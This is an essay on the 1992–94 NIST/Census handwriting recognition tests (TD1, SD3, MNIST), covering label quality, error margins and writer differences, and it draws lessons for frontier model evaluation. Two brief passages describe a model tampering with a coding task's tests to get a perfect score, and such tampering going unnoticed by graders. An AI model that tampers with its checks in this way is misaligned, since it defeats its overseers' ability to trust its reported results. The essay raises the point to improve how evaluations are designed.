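# What early government-run character recognition evaluations teach frontier model evaluation

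## Why the government tested handwriting readers, and what frontier evaluations measure

In 1992 and 1994 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the US Census Bureau tested how well computers read handprinting. This is a form of optical character recognition (OCR), in which a program takes an image of writing and returns the letters and digits in it. Companies, universities and public laboratories from North America and Europe entered their systems. Researchers then turned digit images from the 1992 test into MNIST, a set of 70,000 images that became one of the most reused test sets in machine learning. The organisers published their methods, scores and mistakes in unusual detail, so the tests are a good case study in how an institution measures a machine. They are of practical interest again because laboratories and governments now test frontier models, the most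 capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour.

### The Census Bureau's problem

The United States has counted its population every ten years since 1790, and for the last century or so the work has strained the Census Bureau's technology. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992) begins its account with the punched-card tabulating machines of the late 1800s. In the 1950s, Census staff and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) helped develop the UNIVAC computer and, around the same time, built a scanner that read pencil marks from microfilm. The scanner processed multiple-choice answers for decades but could not read handwritten ones.

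By 1990 that gap was expensive. *The Second Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference* (Geist, Wilkinson and colleagues, 1994) reports that the Bureau collected over 100 million forms that year. Most households got a short form that was nearly all multiple choice. About 17 million got a long form, with up to 33 questions about each person and up to 26 about the home. Many of those questions, such as the ones on ethnic origin, migration, the cost of utilities and occupation, called for handprinted answers. Seven regional offices microfilmed the forms and ran the film through the mark scanners. The long forms then went to operators who typed in the handprinted answers. A partly automatic process turned the typed answers about work into a three-digit code for the person's industry and another for the occupation. Workloads and wages were rising, and budgets were shrinking.

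For almost three decades, the Bureau's staff had heard that machine reading of handwriting was nearly ready, but when they looked closely at the claims, most did not hold up. In the late 1980s they had some reason to look again. Programs had become better at reading machine print, microprocessors were faster, and electronic images were getting cheaper to collect and send. So the Bureau, a possible buyer, asked NIST's Image Recognition Group to help it check the claims properly, which is how the tests began.

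### From the first database to MNIST

*Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996) reports that NIST's group began developing test methods in 1989 for the Internal Revenue Service and the Census Bureau. In 1990 the group published Special Database 1 (SD1), its first collection of handprinting for OCR research. Special Database 3 (SD3) followed in early 1992, with more than 300,000 images of single characters from forms that 2,100 Census field workers filled in.

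Participants in the 1992 Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference (the First Conference) could practice on SD3. The test used NIST Test Data 1 (TD1), about 85,000 characters printed by 500 high school students, which NIST later sold as Special Database 7 (SD7). Participants ran their systems on TD1 at their own sites, sent in the results, and met in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in late May to discuss them. The Second Conference, whose participants met on 15 and 16 February 1994, tested systems on whole answers from real 1990 census forms.

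MNIST also dates from 1994, although it wasn't released until 1998. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges made it, and Burges had sat on the organising committee of both conferences. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) explains that they mixed the field workers' digits with the students' so that training and test images would resemble each other. The version distributed through *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In March 1995, NIST gathered its handprint collection into Special Database 19 (SD19), which has forms from 3,600 writers and over 800,000 character images (NIST, 1995).

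The First Conference set the pattern for the rest. Its organisers wanted to gauge the state of the art in reading handprinted characters, with the census in mind, and to learn what was holding the technology back. They also wanted to know whether new databases of handprinting would help improve it and, if so, what kind. They thought an open test would be the cheapest way to find out. Twenty-nine organisations agreed to take part, and 26 returned results from more than 45 systems. On digits, Wilkinson and colleagues report error rates from under 2 per cent to over 20, with about half the systems below 5.

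Each participant brought a different system trained on different data, so nobody could say for certain what made the best one good. A tighter experiment would have taken one system and varied one part at a time. The organisers knew this but thought a comparison across a broad range of systems mattered more.

They were equally clear about the limits of the scores. They told potential buyers to "use your own application-specific data to thoroughly test the performance" of any system in a realistic setting. The test covered only the recognition of characters that had already been separated, participants ran it unsupervised, and the images did not represent any commercial application. They warned that anyone who bought a system based on these results would "probably encounter a number of serious problems". Geist and colleagues added "Caveat Emptor" when they repeated the warning two years later.

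### Training, testing and the people who write

An invented example illustrates that warning. A parcel company wants a program to read the digits on its delivery slips. The developer collects 6,000 images of digits from slips that the company's drivers have filled in. The training set is 5,000 of these images, each given to the program with the correct digit. The program adjusts itself until it can tell the ten digits apart. The other 1,000 images are the test set. The program receives them without the answers, and the developer compares its output with the reference answers, which are treated as correct for scoring. If the program gets 20 wrong, its error rate is 2 per cent.

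Many systems can also reject a character instead of classifying it. Suppose the program rejects the 100 digits it is least sure of and gets 9 of the remaining 900 wrong. Its rejection rate is 10 per cent and its error rate has fallen to 1 per cent, because Wilkinson and colleagues define the error rate over accepted characters only. An error rate therefore means little without the rejection rate. A company that picks a program with a 1 per cent error rate over a rival with 2 per cent may just be picking the one that rejects more characters, which its clerks then have to read.

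So far the drivers have written every digit. They are the writer population, the group of people whose handwriting the data set samples. Now the company asks its customers to fill in the slips. Some customers put a bar through their sevens, which hardly any driver did, and others write in a hurry on a doorstep. The program hasn't changed, but it gets 70 of the next 1,000 digits wrong, raising its error rate from 2 per cent to 7 per cent. Researchers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use.

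A shift in handwriting is easier to detect when it falls between the training set and the test set than when it falls between the test set and actual use. If the drivers write the training set and the customers write the test set, the score drops and the developer knows there is a problem. Something like this happened at the First Conference, where field workers wrote the practice material and students wrote the test, and crossed sevens were far more common among the students. If the drivers write both sets, the score looks fine and the problem appears only after the sale, when customers start using the program. Careful scoring can't reveal this problem, because the test set contains the same kind of writing the program was trained on. The organisers' advice to test on one's own data addresses this second case.

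### What frontier evaluations measure

Frontier models do far more than read digits, and the tests that matter most for safety measure their potential for harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could carry out a severely harmful act, such as a major cyberattack, or give someone serious help with one. For a cyber evaluation, testers can build a simulated company network, give the model tools and limited computing time, and record how far it gets in breaking in.

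An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including when it has a reason not to. Testers might assign a programming task with automatic checks that no honest solution can pass. The model can report that the checks are faulty, or it can tamper with them to get a perfect score. The task is not meant to measure programming skill, although a more skilled model has more ways to cheat.

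The companies that build frontier models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run such evaluations on their own systems. Independent organisations and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run others. NIST has also returned to evaluating AI systems. In 2023 it became the home of the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

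Developers use the results to decide how to safeguard and deploy their models. Several have written safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. A cyber evaluation can show that a model has reached a threshold, and the company then has to decide whether to tighten its security, filter user requests, restrict access or hold the model back. An alignment evaluation helps a developer decide how far to trust a model, including whether to release it at all and how much work to let it do without a person or another program checking.

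A low error rate at the First Conference was good news for everyone, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation, such as a cyber evaluation, the reassuring result is failure. A model may fail because it cannot do the task or because the testers did not get its best work out of it. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do.

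The organisers of the First Conference implicitly encouraged experiments that might not give a system its best score, and many participants trained on SD3 when their own data might have worked better. This was tolerable in a survey of the state of the art. But a cyber evaluation that doesn't measure a model's best performance could lead a company to underestimate the model's abilities and release it.

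### Comparing systems and judging one

These differences arise because tests are used to answer different questions. A comparison shows which of several systems does better on the same items, while a threshold judgement determines whether one system is good enough, or safe enough, for a given purpose. The two can use identical test items and still need quite different evidence.

Yadav and Bottou use an example to show how much easier the comparison is. Two programs read the same 10,000 digits, and one gets 200 wrong while the other gets 170. Taken separately, their error rates are 2.0 per cent and 1.7 per cent, each with a 95 per cent margin of nearly 0.3 points either way. These ranges overlap, but it may still be possible to tell the programs apart.

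But they read the same digits, and most of their mistakes are shared. Say that 40 digits defeated only the weaker program and 10 defeated only the stronger one. What counts is whether the gap between those two numbers is larger than chance would produce:

n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 × √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

Here n₁₂ is the number of digits that only the weaker program got wrong, and n₂₁ is the number that only the stronger one got wrong. The right-hand side is about 12 and the actual gap is 30, so the ranking is secure.

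Suppose a buyer can accept at most 2 per cent errors. The weaker program's error rate is right at that limit, so the test cannot settle whether it is acceptable. The stronger one seems to pass, but only if the buyer's digits are as easy to read as those in the test. If the buyer's customers write badly enough to raise both error rates by half, the stronger program makes 2.55 per cent errors and fails, though it is still the better of the two. A change of writers can also affect comparisons by hurting one system more than another, and Wilkinson and colleagues suspected that even slight changes in the source data might do so. But a flaw in the test that affects every system alike mostly leaves their ranking unchanged, while it directly affects whether each one appears to meet a threshold.

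The Census Bureau also had a threshold question. Geist and colleagues reasoned that a combination of machines and typists would be worth buying only if it made no more errors than typists alone and cost less. The conferences helped to frame that question, but their organisers told buyers to answer it with other tests. The Bureau eventually made the change. Route Fifty's *Census revs up 10,000 systems* (2000) describes four contractor-run centres using character recognition for the 2000 census, whereas ten years earlier workers had typed in everything handwritten.

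Machine-learning researchers continued to compare methods but had little need for the threshold. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), MNIST was meant for comparing methods from the beginning, and for several years LeCun kept an informal table of the best results on a personal website. Researchers with a new method want to know whether it beats the old one, and a shared test set is a good way to find out, even when its digits don't look like those on real mail.

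A company about to release a frontier model can use comparisons too, such as with its previous model. But a new model can be safer than every rival and still be too dangerous to release, or be the most capable model yet and fall well short of a capability threshold. The handwriting tests mostly ranked systems, while frontier evaluators often have to judge whether a single system is safe enough, and that system may be able to recognise the test and change its behaviour. How much of what NIST learned about ranking systems still applies to such judgements?

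## How the 1992 test images and reference answers were made

An error rate measures how often a system's answers disagree with a list of reference answers, which someone has to make. *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1992) describes how NIST made the list for TD1, the test set of the First Conference. The process is easiest to follow with a single digit, such as a 4 that one of the 500 high school students printed in a hurry, with the top nearly closed, so that it looks a lot like a 9.

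### From a box on the form to the CD-ROM

Each student filled in a one-page form as a short exercise in a maths or science class. The form had a space for the date, boxes in which to copy out given digits and letters, and a larger box for the preamble to the US Constitution. NIST used 30 of the boxes, which held 130 digits, a capital alphabet and a lower-case alphabet. That makes 182 characters per student and 91,000 for the whole group. The field workers whose handwriting is in SD3 had filled in a version of the same form. Their copies could have yielded 382,200 characters, but the database contains only about 300,000.

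A scanner turned each form into a black-and-white image, fine enough that a character 5 millimetres square took up 3,600 pixels. Software then found the boxes and cut their contents into single characters, a step called segmentation. The program NIST used for SD3 couldn't separate characters that touched, sometimes split a character with a vertical gap, and cut 11.2 per cent of characters wrongly. NIST used a newer program for TD1, which complicates comparisons between the two sets.

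NIST first labelled the SD3 images with software that matched them, in order, to the characters the form had told the writer to print. But if the software had cut one digit in two, the labels after it could all be off by one place. A laboratory worker therefore compared every image with its proposed label and kept it, changed the label or threw the image out. This took about six months. Some errors remained in the lower-case training files. The call for participation, which Wilkinson and colleagues reprint in the conference report, warned that up to 30 per cent of the letters in them were really small capitals, because writers had printed capitals where the form asked for lower case.

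NIST did not have six months for TD1. It did have a recognition program by then, which could label about 90 per cent of the characters correctly. That is far too poor for a set of reference answers but good enough to sort images into piles for people to go through. They did so in three passes:

1. In the checking pass, a person saw up to 1,024 images on one screen, all with the same label, and marked the ones that did not belong. The rest went into the test set for good.
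2. In the correcting pass, a person looked one by one at the marked images and at those the program had rejected. The person could confirm the label, change it, or discard the image as neither a letter nor a digit. Images that survived went back to a checking screen.
3. Several people shared this work, so an image could bounce between the two passes for as long as they disagreed. A final "sanity" pass put a stop to that. It was one more round of checking, and any image that a checker marked was out.

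A marked image therefore got into the test only if a corrector's label for it passed a check. The corrector and the checker may have been the same person.

Suppose the program takes the 4 for a 9. The image then appears on a screen of 9s. If the checker lets it through, 9 becomes the reference answer, and every system that correctly reads the image as a 4 is marked wrong. If the checker flags it, a corrector sees it alone and probably calls it a 4, and it should then pass easily on a screen of 4s. Either way, the image goes on the test CD-ROM without a label, in one of 293 files of digits. Under the schedule, participants had from 13 to 27 April 1992 to send back an answer for every image.

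### What the labelling did to the test

NIST didn't rely on the form alone because students sometimes swapped characters as they copied and, according to Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, some wrote the wrong thing on purpose. The reference answers therefore record what readers at NIST took each character to be, which was usually but not always what the student meant.

The set also lost images during preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues give a total of "about 85000", but their counts of 58,646 digits, 11,941 capitals and 12,000 lower-case letters add up to 82,587, about 9 per cent short of the possible 91,000. Bad cuts and unreadable shapes must account for much of the gap. Such characters are probably harder to recognize than most, so losing them made the test somewhat easier than reading the original forms.

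Wilkinson, Garris and Geist thought TD1 probably still contained ambiguous characters after checking, and they partly blamed the checking screens. Someone looking at a screen full of 4s will tend to accept a shape they would have called a 9 if they had seen it alone, but the systems in the test had no such hint. A program had assigned the first labels, and its mistakes were most likely to remain on the images that were hardest to classify. NIST entered its own systems in the test, and any that tended to make the same mistakes would have scored better as a result. They can't have gained much, since the three that NIST submitted on time misread between 7.7 and 9.7 per cent of the digits.

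It isn't obvious that a test should leave ambiguous characters out. They occur on real forms, and a good system ought to recognise them as ambiguous. To show how bad things can get, Wilkinson, Garris and Geist drew four shapes that between them can stand for all ten digits. One could be a 1 or a 7, one a 3 or a 5, and one a 4 or a 9, while the last could be a 0, 2, 6 or 8. They describe each image i by ten probabilities:

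p(i,0) + p(i,1) + … + p(i,9) = 1

Here p(i,j) is the chance, over a given set of writers and readers, that image i represents the digit j. The best any system can do is to choose the most probable digit each time. It follows that even a perfect system has an expected error rate of

average over all images of (1 − the largest p(i,j) for that image)

If 2 per cent of the images were equally likely to be either of two digits and the rest were clear, this floor would be 1 per cent. Reference answers don't show the floor, because each one replaces the ten probabilities with a single digit.

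Wilkinson and colleagues report that a person who read the first 10,000 digits in TD1 without seeing the labels disagreed with the reference answers on 1.57 per cent of them. The person worked at about two digits a second for an hour or two at a stretch, so some of those 157 disagreements are surely lapses of attention. Others will be doubtful or wrong labels, but the figure doesn't show how many. According to NIST's *LEGACY* page, a floppy disk that came with the test CD-ROM holds the reference answers and a "plurality hypothesis" file, apparently the most common answer among the systems. Images on which the systems agree with each other but not with the reference answer are a good place to start looking for doubtful or wrong labels.

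### The scores and their margins

Letters gave the systems more trouble than digits. About half of them stayed below 5 per cent errors on digits, but for capitals the halfway mark was about 10 per cent and for lower-case letters about 20, when the systems had to answer every item. The spread was wide, as five of the systems in Wilkinson and colleagues' results show:

| System | Digits (% wrong) | Capitals (% wrong) | Lower case (% wrong) |
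|---|---|---|---|
| AEG | 3.43 ± 0.23 | 3.74 ± 0.82 | 12.74 ± 0.75 |
| IBM | 3.49 ± 0.12 | 6.41 ± 0.80 | 15.42 ± 0.95 |
| Com Com Systems | 4.56 ± 0.91 | 16.94 ± 0.99 | 48.00 ± 1.87 |
| NIST (first system) | 7.74 ± 0.31 | 13.85 ± 0.83 | 18.58 ± 1.12 |
| Valencia (first system) | 17.95 ± 0.59 | 24.18 ± 1.00 | 31.60 ± 1.33 |

The ± figures are easy to misread. NIST divided the test into ten contiguous blocks and scored each one separately. The main figure is the mean of the ten error rates, and the ± figure is their standard deviation:

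s = √[ Σ (eₖ − ē)² / 9 ]

where eₖ is the error rate on block k and ē is the mean. So ± 0.23 describes how much AEG's score moved from one tenth of the test to another. The uncertainty of the mean itself is smaller by a factor of √10, or about 0.07 points. AEG's 0.23 is roughly what chance alone would produce in blocks of some 5,900 digits. Com Com's 0.91 is more than three times what chance would produce, so its errors must have bunched in certain parts of the test. The larger margins on letters partly reflect the fact that there were only about a fifth as many capitals, or lower-case letters, as digits.

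All ten blocks came from the same group of students and went through the same labelling. If the students write differently from the public, or if 1 per cent of the reference answers in every block are wrong, the mean shifts but the ± figure stays about the same. Wrong reference answers at that rate barely matter when a system gets 20 per cent of the items wrong, but they could account for half of the recorded mistakes when it gets 2 per cent wrong. Reference answers therefore need to become more accurate as systems improve, which hasn't happened in some frontier tests.

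### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. Each problem needed a solution that was easy to check, hard to guess and not already published. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using the company's Codex tool with web access, solved 49 of them.

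Astra at first seemed to have done worse, because the organisers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they took these answers back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in every such case. An automated analysis after the final runs also found two problems that did not fully specify a convention, and the organisers now accept each convention that the systems chose. Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem that required finding a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other system solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues concede that its solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt".

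The corrections they describe began with answers that Astra had apparently got wrong. Rechecking those answers alone can only raise the score, because it misses any problem on which the model and the expert made the same mistake. This is probably a small problem here, since the answers are decimals or sequences of whole numbers, and two separate mistakes will rarely produce the same one. With handwritten digits, a program and a checker can easily both read a 4 as a 9. A common source, such as a published formula with an error in it, could still lead to a shared mistake. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to work out their solutions.

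*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found much worse problems in six established benchmarks. For four of them, physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. They attributed only 12 of the failures to the model. In 143 cases the question or its reference answer was defective, and in the other 95 the model was right but the grader had not recognised its answer. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity. One question asked for an electron's time of flight but gave no distances or times to calculate it from.

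Those 250 questions are a selected group, since nobody reviewed the 252 that the model had passed. This also affects the corrected scores. Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, had 202 text-only physics questions. The team dropped 86 as defective, all of them apparent failures, and Sol's average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly, so dropping them didn't simply remove its failures. That is fair, but any defective questions that the model passed are still in the set.

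The other two benchmarks give better evidence, because experts reviewed every question in the sample, whether or not the model had seemed to fail it. In CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, they found defects in 30 of 50 questions. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent with the same grader. In CritPt, a set of research-level problems, they found defects in 21 of the 56 questions they reviewed. Sol's score rose from a published 32.3 per cent to 87.5, but the repairs explain little of that rise, because Sol already scored 82.6 per cent on the unrepaired questions when graded against reference answers the reviewers had worked out themselves.

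Benchmarks outside physics also contain errors. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which found that about 30 per cent of the answers to chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. Later audits found defects even in software tests that experts had already cleaned up, such as SWE-bench Verified.

### Checking a model that may know more than the checker

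A person at NIST could settle most doubtful 4s by looking at them. Someone who checks Astra's answer to a problem in quantum gravity may need a day and still be worse at the calculation than Astra. Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they could not find enough people in the right subfields.

It helps if the checker forms a view before seeing anyone else's. Reviewers of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark were told to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. On the other four benchmarks, reviewers saw the model's response, the reference solution and a preliminary AI-written review. As with the screen full of 4s, a person was deciding whether to object to a machine's initial judgement. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on 56 of them, so the judgements were far from automatic, but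 we can't tell from the disagreements how far the preliminary review swayed both people. A stricter design would withhold that review and show the two answers without identifying which came from the model.

Some errors are also much easier to detect than to avoid. One problem in Humanity's Last Exam is to find the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between stars in the sky. The reference answer was −√2. The correct value, which the model gave, is 2 − √2. Since a cosine is never greater than 1, neither part of the ratio can be negative, and a checker could reject the reference answer without knowing any relativity. Checks on signs, units and simple limiting cases won't prove an answer right, but they take little effort and don't require the checker to outdo the model. In mathematics, a proof that a computer can verify removes most of the need to trust either the checker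 or the model.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. In three of its four attempts at another question from the same exam, Sol took an extra minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. Different models are trained on much the same literature, so they may well make the same mistake.

Benchmark makers can also do more of this work before anyone takes the test. For the benchmark in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), the makers admitted a physics task only after reproducing its reference result. *PHYRD* (2026) introduces a physics benchmark that will grow over time, and calls for version records and a check of the premises, derivations and scoring rules at each update. The records matter because, once the answer key has changed, a score means little unless readers know which version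 of the key was used to grade it.

Wrong reference answers made the physics models look weaker than they were, and an error in that direction is a particular concern for a dangerous-capability evaluation. If a set of questions about hazardous biology had the same fault, a model's capability could exceed a threshold while its score stayed below it. Reviewing the apparent failures would catch that. In an alignment evaluation, the more serious mistake is usually a false pass, as when a model tampers with its tests in a way the grader doesn't recognise. Auditors who reviewed only the failures would miss it, so they would also have to examine a random sample of the passes.

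## How differences between writers changed the measured error

A test with perfect reference answers can still mislead a buyer if the people whose handwriting it contains print differently from the buyer's customers. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, most participants in the First Conference thought the students' characters in TD1 looked different from the field workers' in SD3 and were harder to read. They were right, at least about digits. NIST's first study of the difference rightly stopped short of the usual explanation, that Census workers print more neatly than teenagers.

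### Who filled in the forms

The SD3 writers were permanent field staff of the Census Bureau. Wilkinson and colleagues report that 2,100 of 3,400 such workers filled in and returned the form as part of the 1990 census programme. Wilson and colleagues later reported that 3,000 forms were mailed. Either way, at least 900 people did not reply, and nobody knows how they print. The 500 students had much less choice, because they filled in the form during class.

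Wilkinson and colleagues suspected that this mattered. The field workers who replied were clearly more motivated than those who didn't, and perhaps more than students who had to fill in the form during a lesson. They also thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of the general public filling in a census form. This is a sensible guess, but they had no measurements of the public to support it. If it is right, the high school students were better stand-ins for the public than the Census Bureau's own staff. The Second Conference avoided the problem by using forms that the public had filled in.

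The most visible difference was the crossed, European-style sevens of the students, whom Wilkinson and colleagues call "more diverse and cosmopolitan". Kodak's entries show how much this habit could raise the error rate. The company submitted two versions of its digit reader, identical except that it had added crossed sevens to SD3 before training the second. The error rate fell from 4.7 per cent to 4.1. On a test of 58,646 digits, that is nearly 400 fewer mistakes, or about a seventh of the total.

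AEG, a German company, trained its official entry on SD3 and got 3.4 per cent of the digits wrong. After the conference it repeated the digit test using its own training data and got 2.9 per cent wrong. This is weaker evidence about the effect of writers than Kodak's result, because AEG's data may also have differed from SD3 in size or quality, and the company already knew how its first attempt had gone.

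All the participants who had trained on SD3 thought a better training set would have lowered their error rates on the test. They were probably right, but other things also raised their error rates. After the conference, NIST made some simple changes to one of its own systems and cut its digit error from 7.7 per cent to 5.0, a bigger gain than Kodak or AEG got from new training data.

### One classifier and two groups of writers

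One participant suggested a more systematic comparison. Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, carried it out by training the same simple classifier on each group in turn and testing it on both. For digits, it worked like this:

1. Grother took the digits of the first 500 writers in SD3 and of all 500 writers in TD1, and divided each set into ten blocks of 50 writers.
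2. Each image was a grid of 1,024 black or white pixels. Grother reduced it to 48 numbers with the Karhunen–Loève transform, a method that finds the patterns along which a collection of images varies most and records how strongly each image shows them.
3. To read an unknown digit, the classifier measured its distance from every training image. Each training image then voted for its own digit, with close images counting far more than distant ones.
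4. To test within one set, Grother trained the classifier on nine blocks, or 450 writers, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every block had served as the test. To test across sets, Grother trained it on 450 writers from one set and tested it on all ten blocks of the other.

The vote in the third step is a sum over all the training images that show a given digit k:

score for k = Σ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

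Here d is the distance between the unknown image and a training image, and σ sets how quickly a vote fades with distance. Grother used a σ of 3.0 for digits. The classifier chooses the digit with the highest score. Like other nearest-neighbour methods, it keeps every training example instead of reducing them to a set of weights. Grother thought such methods handled rare shapes such as crossed sevens better, because a neural network tends to learn little from a shape that appears only a few times in its training data.

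Grother did the same for letters, with slightly fewer SD3 writers because the software had extracted no capitals from 20 of the forms and no lower-case letters from 10. The table gives the mean percentage of characters the classifier got wrong. As in the conference scores, the ± figure is the standard deviation over ten blocks.

| Characters | Training writers | Errors on Census workers (%) | Errors on students (%) |
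|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Census workers | 1.7 ± 0.3 | 6.8 ± 0.4 |
| Digits | Students | 3.5 ± 0.3 | 3.8 ± 0.5 |
| Capitals | Census workers | 14.2 ± 1.4 | 19.4 ± 1.4 |
| Capitals | Students | 19.3 ± 1.7 | 16.5 ± 1.4 |
| Lower case | Census workers | 19.6 ± 1.4 | 23.5 ± 1.4 |
| Lower case | Students | 25.9 ± 1.8 | 19.2 ± 1.1 |

In the first row, the classifier's error rate was 1.7 per cent or 6.8 per cent depending on whose handwriting was in the test, with essentially the same training. A developer who owned only SD3 would have measured the lower figure and had no reason to doubt it. Keeping the training writers out of the test would not have helped, although it is normally a sensible precaution. Grother divided the sets by writer, and the error rate was still 1.7 per cent because the new writers belonged to the same group as the old ones.

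When the classifier learned from students instead, it did about equally well on both groups. Grother checked the gaps with a t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error:

t = (ē₁ − ē₂) / √(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

where ē₁ and ē₂ are the two mean error rates and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations. For the classifier that learned from Census workers, t was 28.5, far beyond anything chance would produce. For the one that learned from students it was 1.4, which chance could easily explain.

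Grother fairly concluded that the students' digits were the more general set, but went too far in calling TD1 a "superset" of SD3. If the students' digits had covered the Census workers' styles as well as the Census workers' own digits did, training on them would have given about 1.7 per cent errors on SD3. It gave 3.5 per cent, twice as many. The students' set probably had fewer good examples of each style, because the same number of writers covered a wider range.

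For both capitals and lower case, the classifier read each group's letters best when it had learned from that group, and it did clearly worse on the other group's letters. Neither set was therefore more general than the other. The worst result came when a classifier learned from the students and read the Census workers' lower-case letters. One possible reason is that many of the supposed lower-case letters in SD3, the Census workers' set, were really small capitals, as NIST had warned participants.

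Grother also compared the images without classifying them, by adding up how much each pixel varied across a set. The students' digits varied 11 per cent more than the Census workers'. But the Census workers' capitals varied about 13 per cent more than the students', and their lower-case letters about 16 per cent more. So a general tendency to print more erratically doesn't explain why the students' digits were harder to read.

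Another of Grother's calculations suggests that crossed sevens were only part of the difference. It estimates how much the two groups' versions of the same digit overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for identical distributions. If the bar through the stem were the main difference, sevens should have overlapped the least, but their figure was 56, higher than for sixes (45), fours (50) and twos (52). Eights overlapped the most, at 75. The calculation assumes that the images are normally distributed, which Grother concedes is "certainly untrue" of black-and-white images, so the exact order may not mean much. Still, a developer who fixed only the sevens would probably have left other differences in place.

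### Which group should a developer train on?

The digit results can illustrate how a choice of training set depends on who will use the system. Suppose a share p of the real writers print like the students and the rest print like the Census workers who replied. The expected error rates, in per cent, are then:

after training on Census workers: 1.7(1 − p) + 6.8p = 1.7 + 5.1p

after training on students: 3.5(1 − p) + 3.8p = 3.5 + 0.3p

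The two expected error rates are equal when 4.8p = 1.8, so p = 0.375. The Census workers' digits make the better training set if fewer than three in eight writers resemble the students, and the students' digits are better above that share. With p at 0.1, the expected error rate is 2.2 per cent after training on the Census workers' digits and 3.5 per cent after training on the students'. With p at 0.7, the rates are 5.3 and 3.7 per cent.

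A developer could easily get this wrong because some people didn't return the form. Suppose a developer wants a system to read the handprinting of all 3,400 field workers, and trains it on SD3 because SD3 came from those workers. But 1,300 of them never replied. If all 1,300 printed like the students, p would be 0.38, and the two training sets would be about equally good. The system trained on SD3 would then make about 3.6 per cent errors in use, more than twice the 1.7 per cent that a test on the returned forms would give. Nobody knows whether the missing workers printed like the students, and a test on the returned forms couldn't reveal it.

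A developer who doesn't know p might reasonably train on the students' writing. The error rate would then stay between 3.5 and 3.8 per cent whatever the mix, whereas training on the Census workers' writing could give anything from 1.7 to 6.8 per cent. At worst, choosing the students raises the error rate by 1.8 points compared with the alternative, and choosing the Census workers raises it by 3.0. Grother's experiment didn't include a third option, training on both groups, though the makers of MNIST later mixed the two.

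For letters, the same calculation gives a different crossover, about 0.64 for capitals and 0.59 for lower case, so students would have to be a clear majority before their letters made the better training set. A census form has both digits and letters, so a developer could sensibly use different training writers for each.

These figures are only an illustration. Grother had not tuned the classifier very carefully and warned readers to compare the error rates rather than rely on their absolute values. A better classifier could move the crossover a long way. Real writers also don't fall into two distinct groups, one printing like Census workers and the other like students in Maryland.

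### Were the writers really the cause?

The two sets contain only the characters left after software had cut up the forms and people had checked the results, although the discussion so far has treated them simply as samples of two groups' handwriting. For SD3, NIST used an older program that couldn't separate touching characters.

Each set of 500 forms should have contained 65,000 digits, but NIST ended up with 58,646 from the students and about 9 per cent fewer, 53,449, from the Census workers. If the missing digits were the hard ones, the Census workers' printing would look neater than it was. Grother did not conclude from the cleaner digits in SD3 that the people who wrote them had printed more neatly.

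A rough calculation suggests that the missing digits could explain part of the gap between the groups, but probably not all of it. If the newer program had recovered as many digits from the Census workers' forms as it did from the students', the classifier would have had another 5,197 to read. It made about 910 mistakes on the Census workers' digits it did see, and would have needed nearly 4,000 on the larger set to reach an error rate of 6.8 per cent. It would therefore have had to misread about 59 per cent of the extra digits, which seems a lot for digits that a person at NIST could still read and label. If it had misread a quarter of them, its error rate on Census workers would have risen from 1.7 per cent to about 3.8, closing more than a third of the gap.

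Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the explanation based on different writers "has not been proven". Five months later, Grother wrote that it "remains only a possible conclusion". Both reports add that the results for letters weaken the case, since the students' letters were not harder overall. I think this objection is stronger against one version of the explanation than against another.

This result counts against the idea that students print badly. They may still print differently, since each group's letters were easier to recognize for a classifier trained on that group.

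The crossed sevens are also evidence that the writers differed. Neither program could add a bar to a seven. The older program may have lost more crossed sevens, since a bar can touch the next digit, but it is hard to believe that this made them so much rarer in SD3. At least part of Kodak's improvement must therefore have come from a real difference in how people print.

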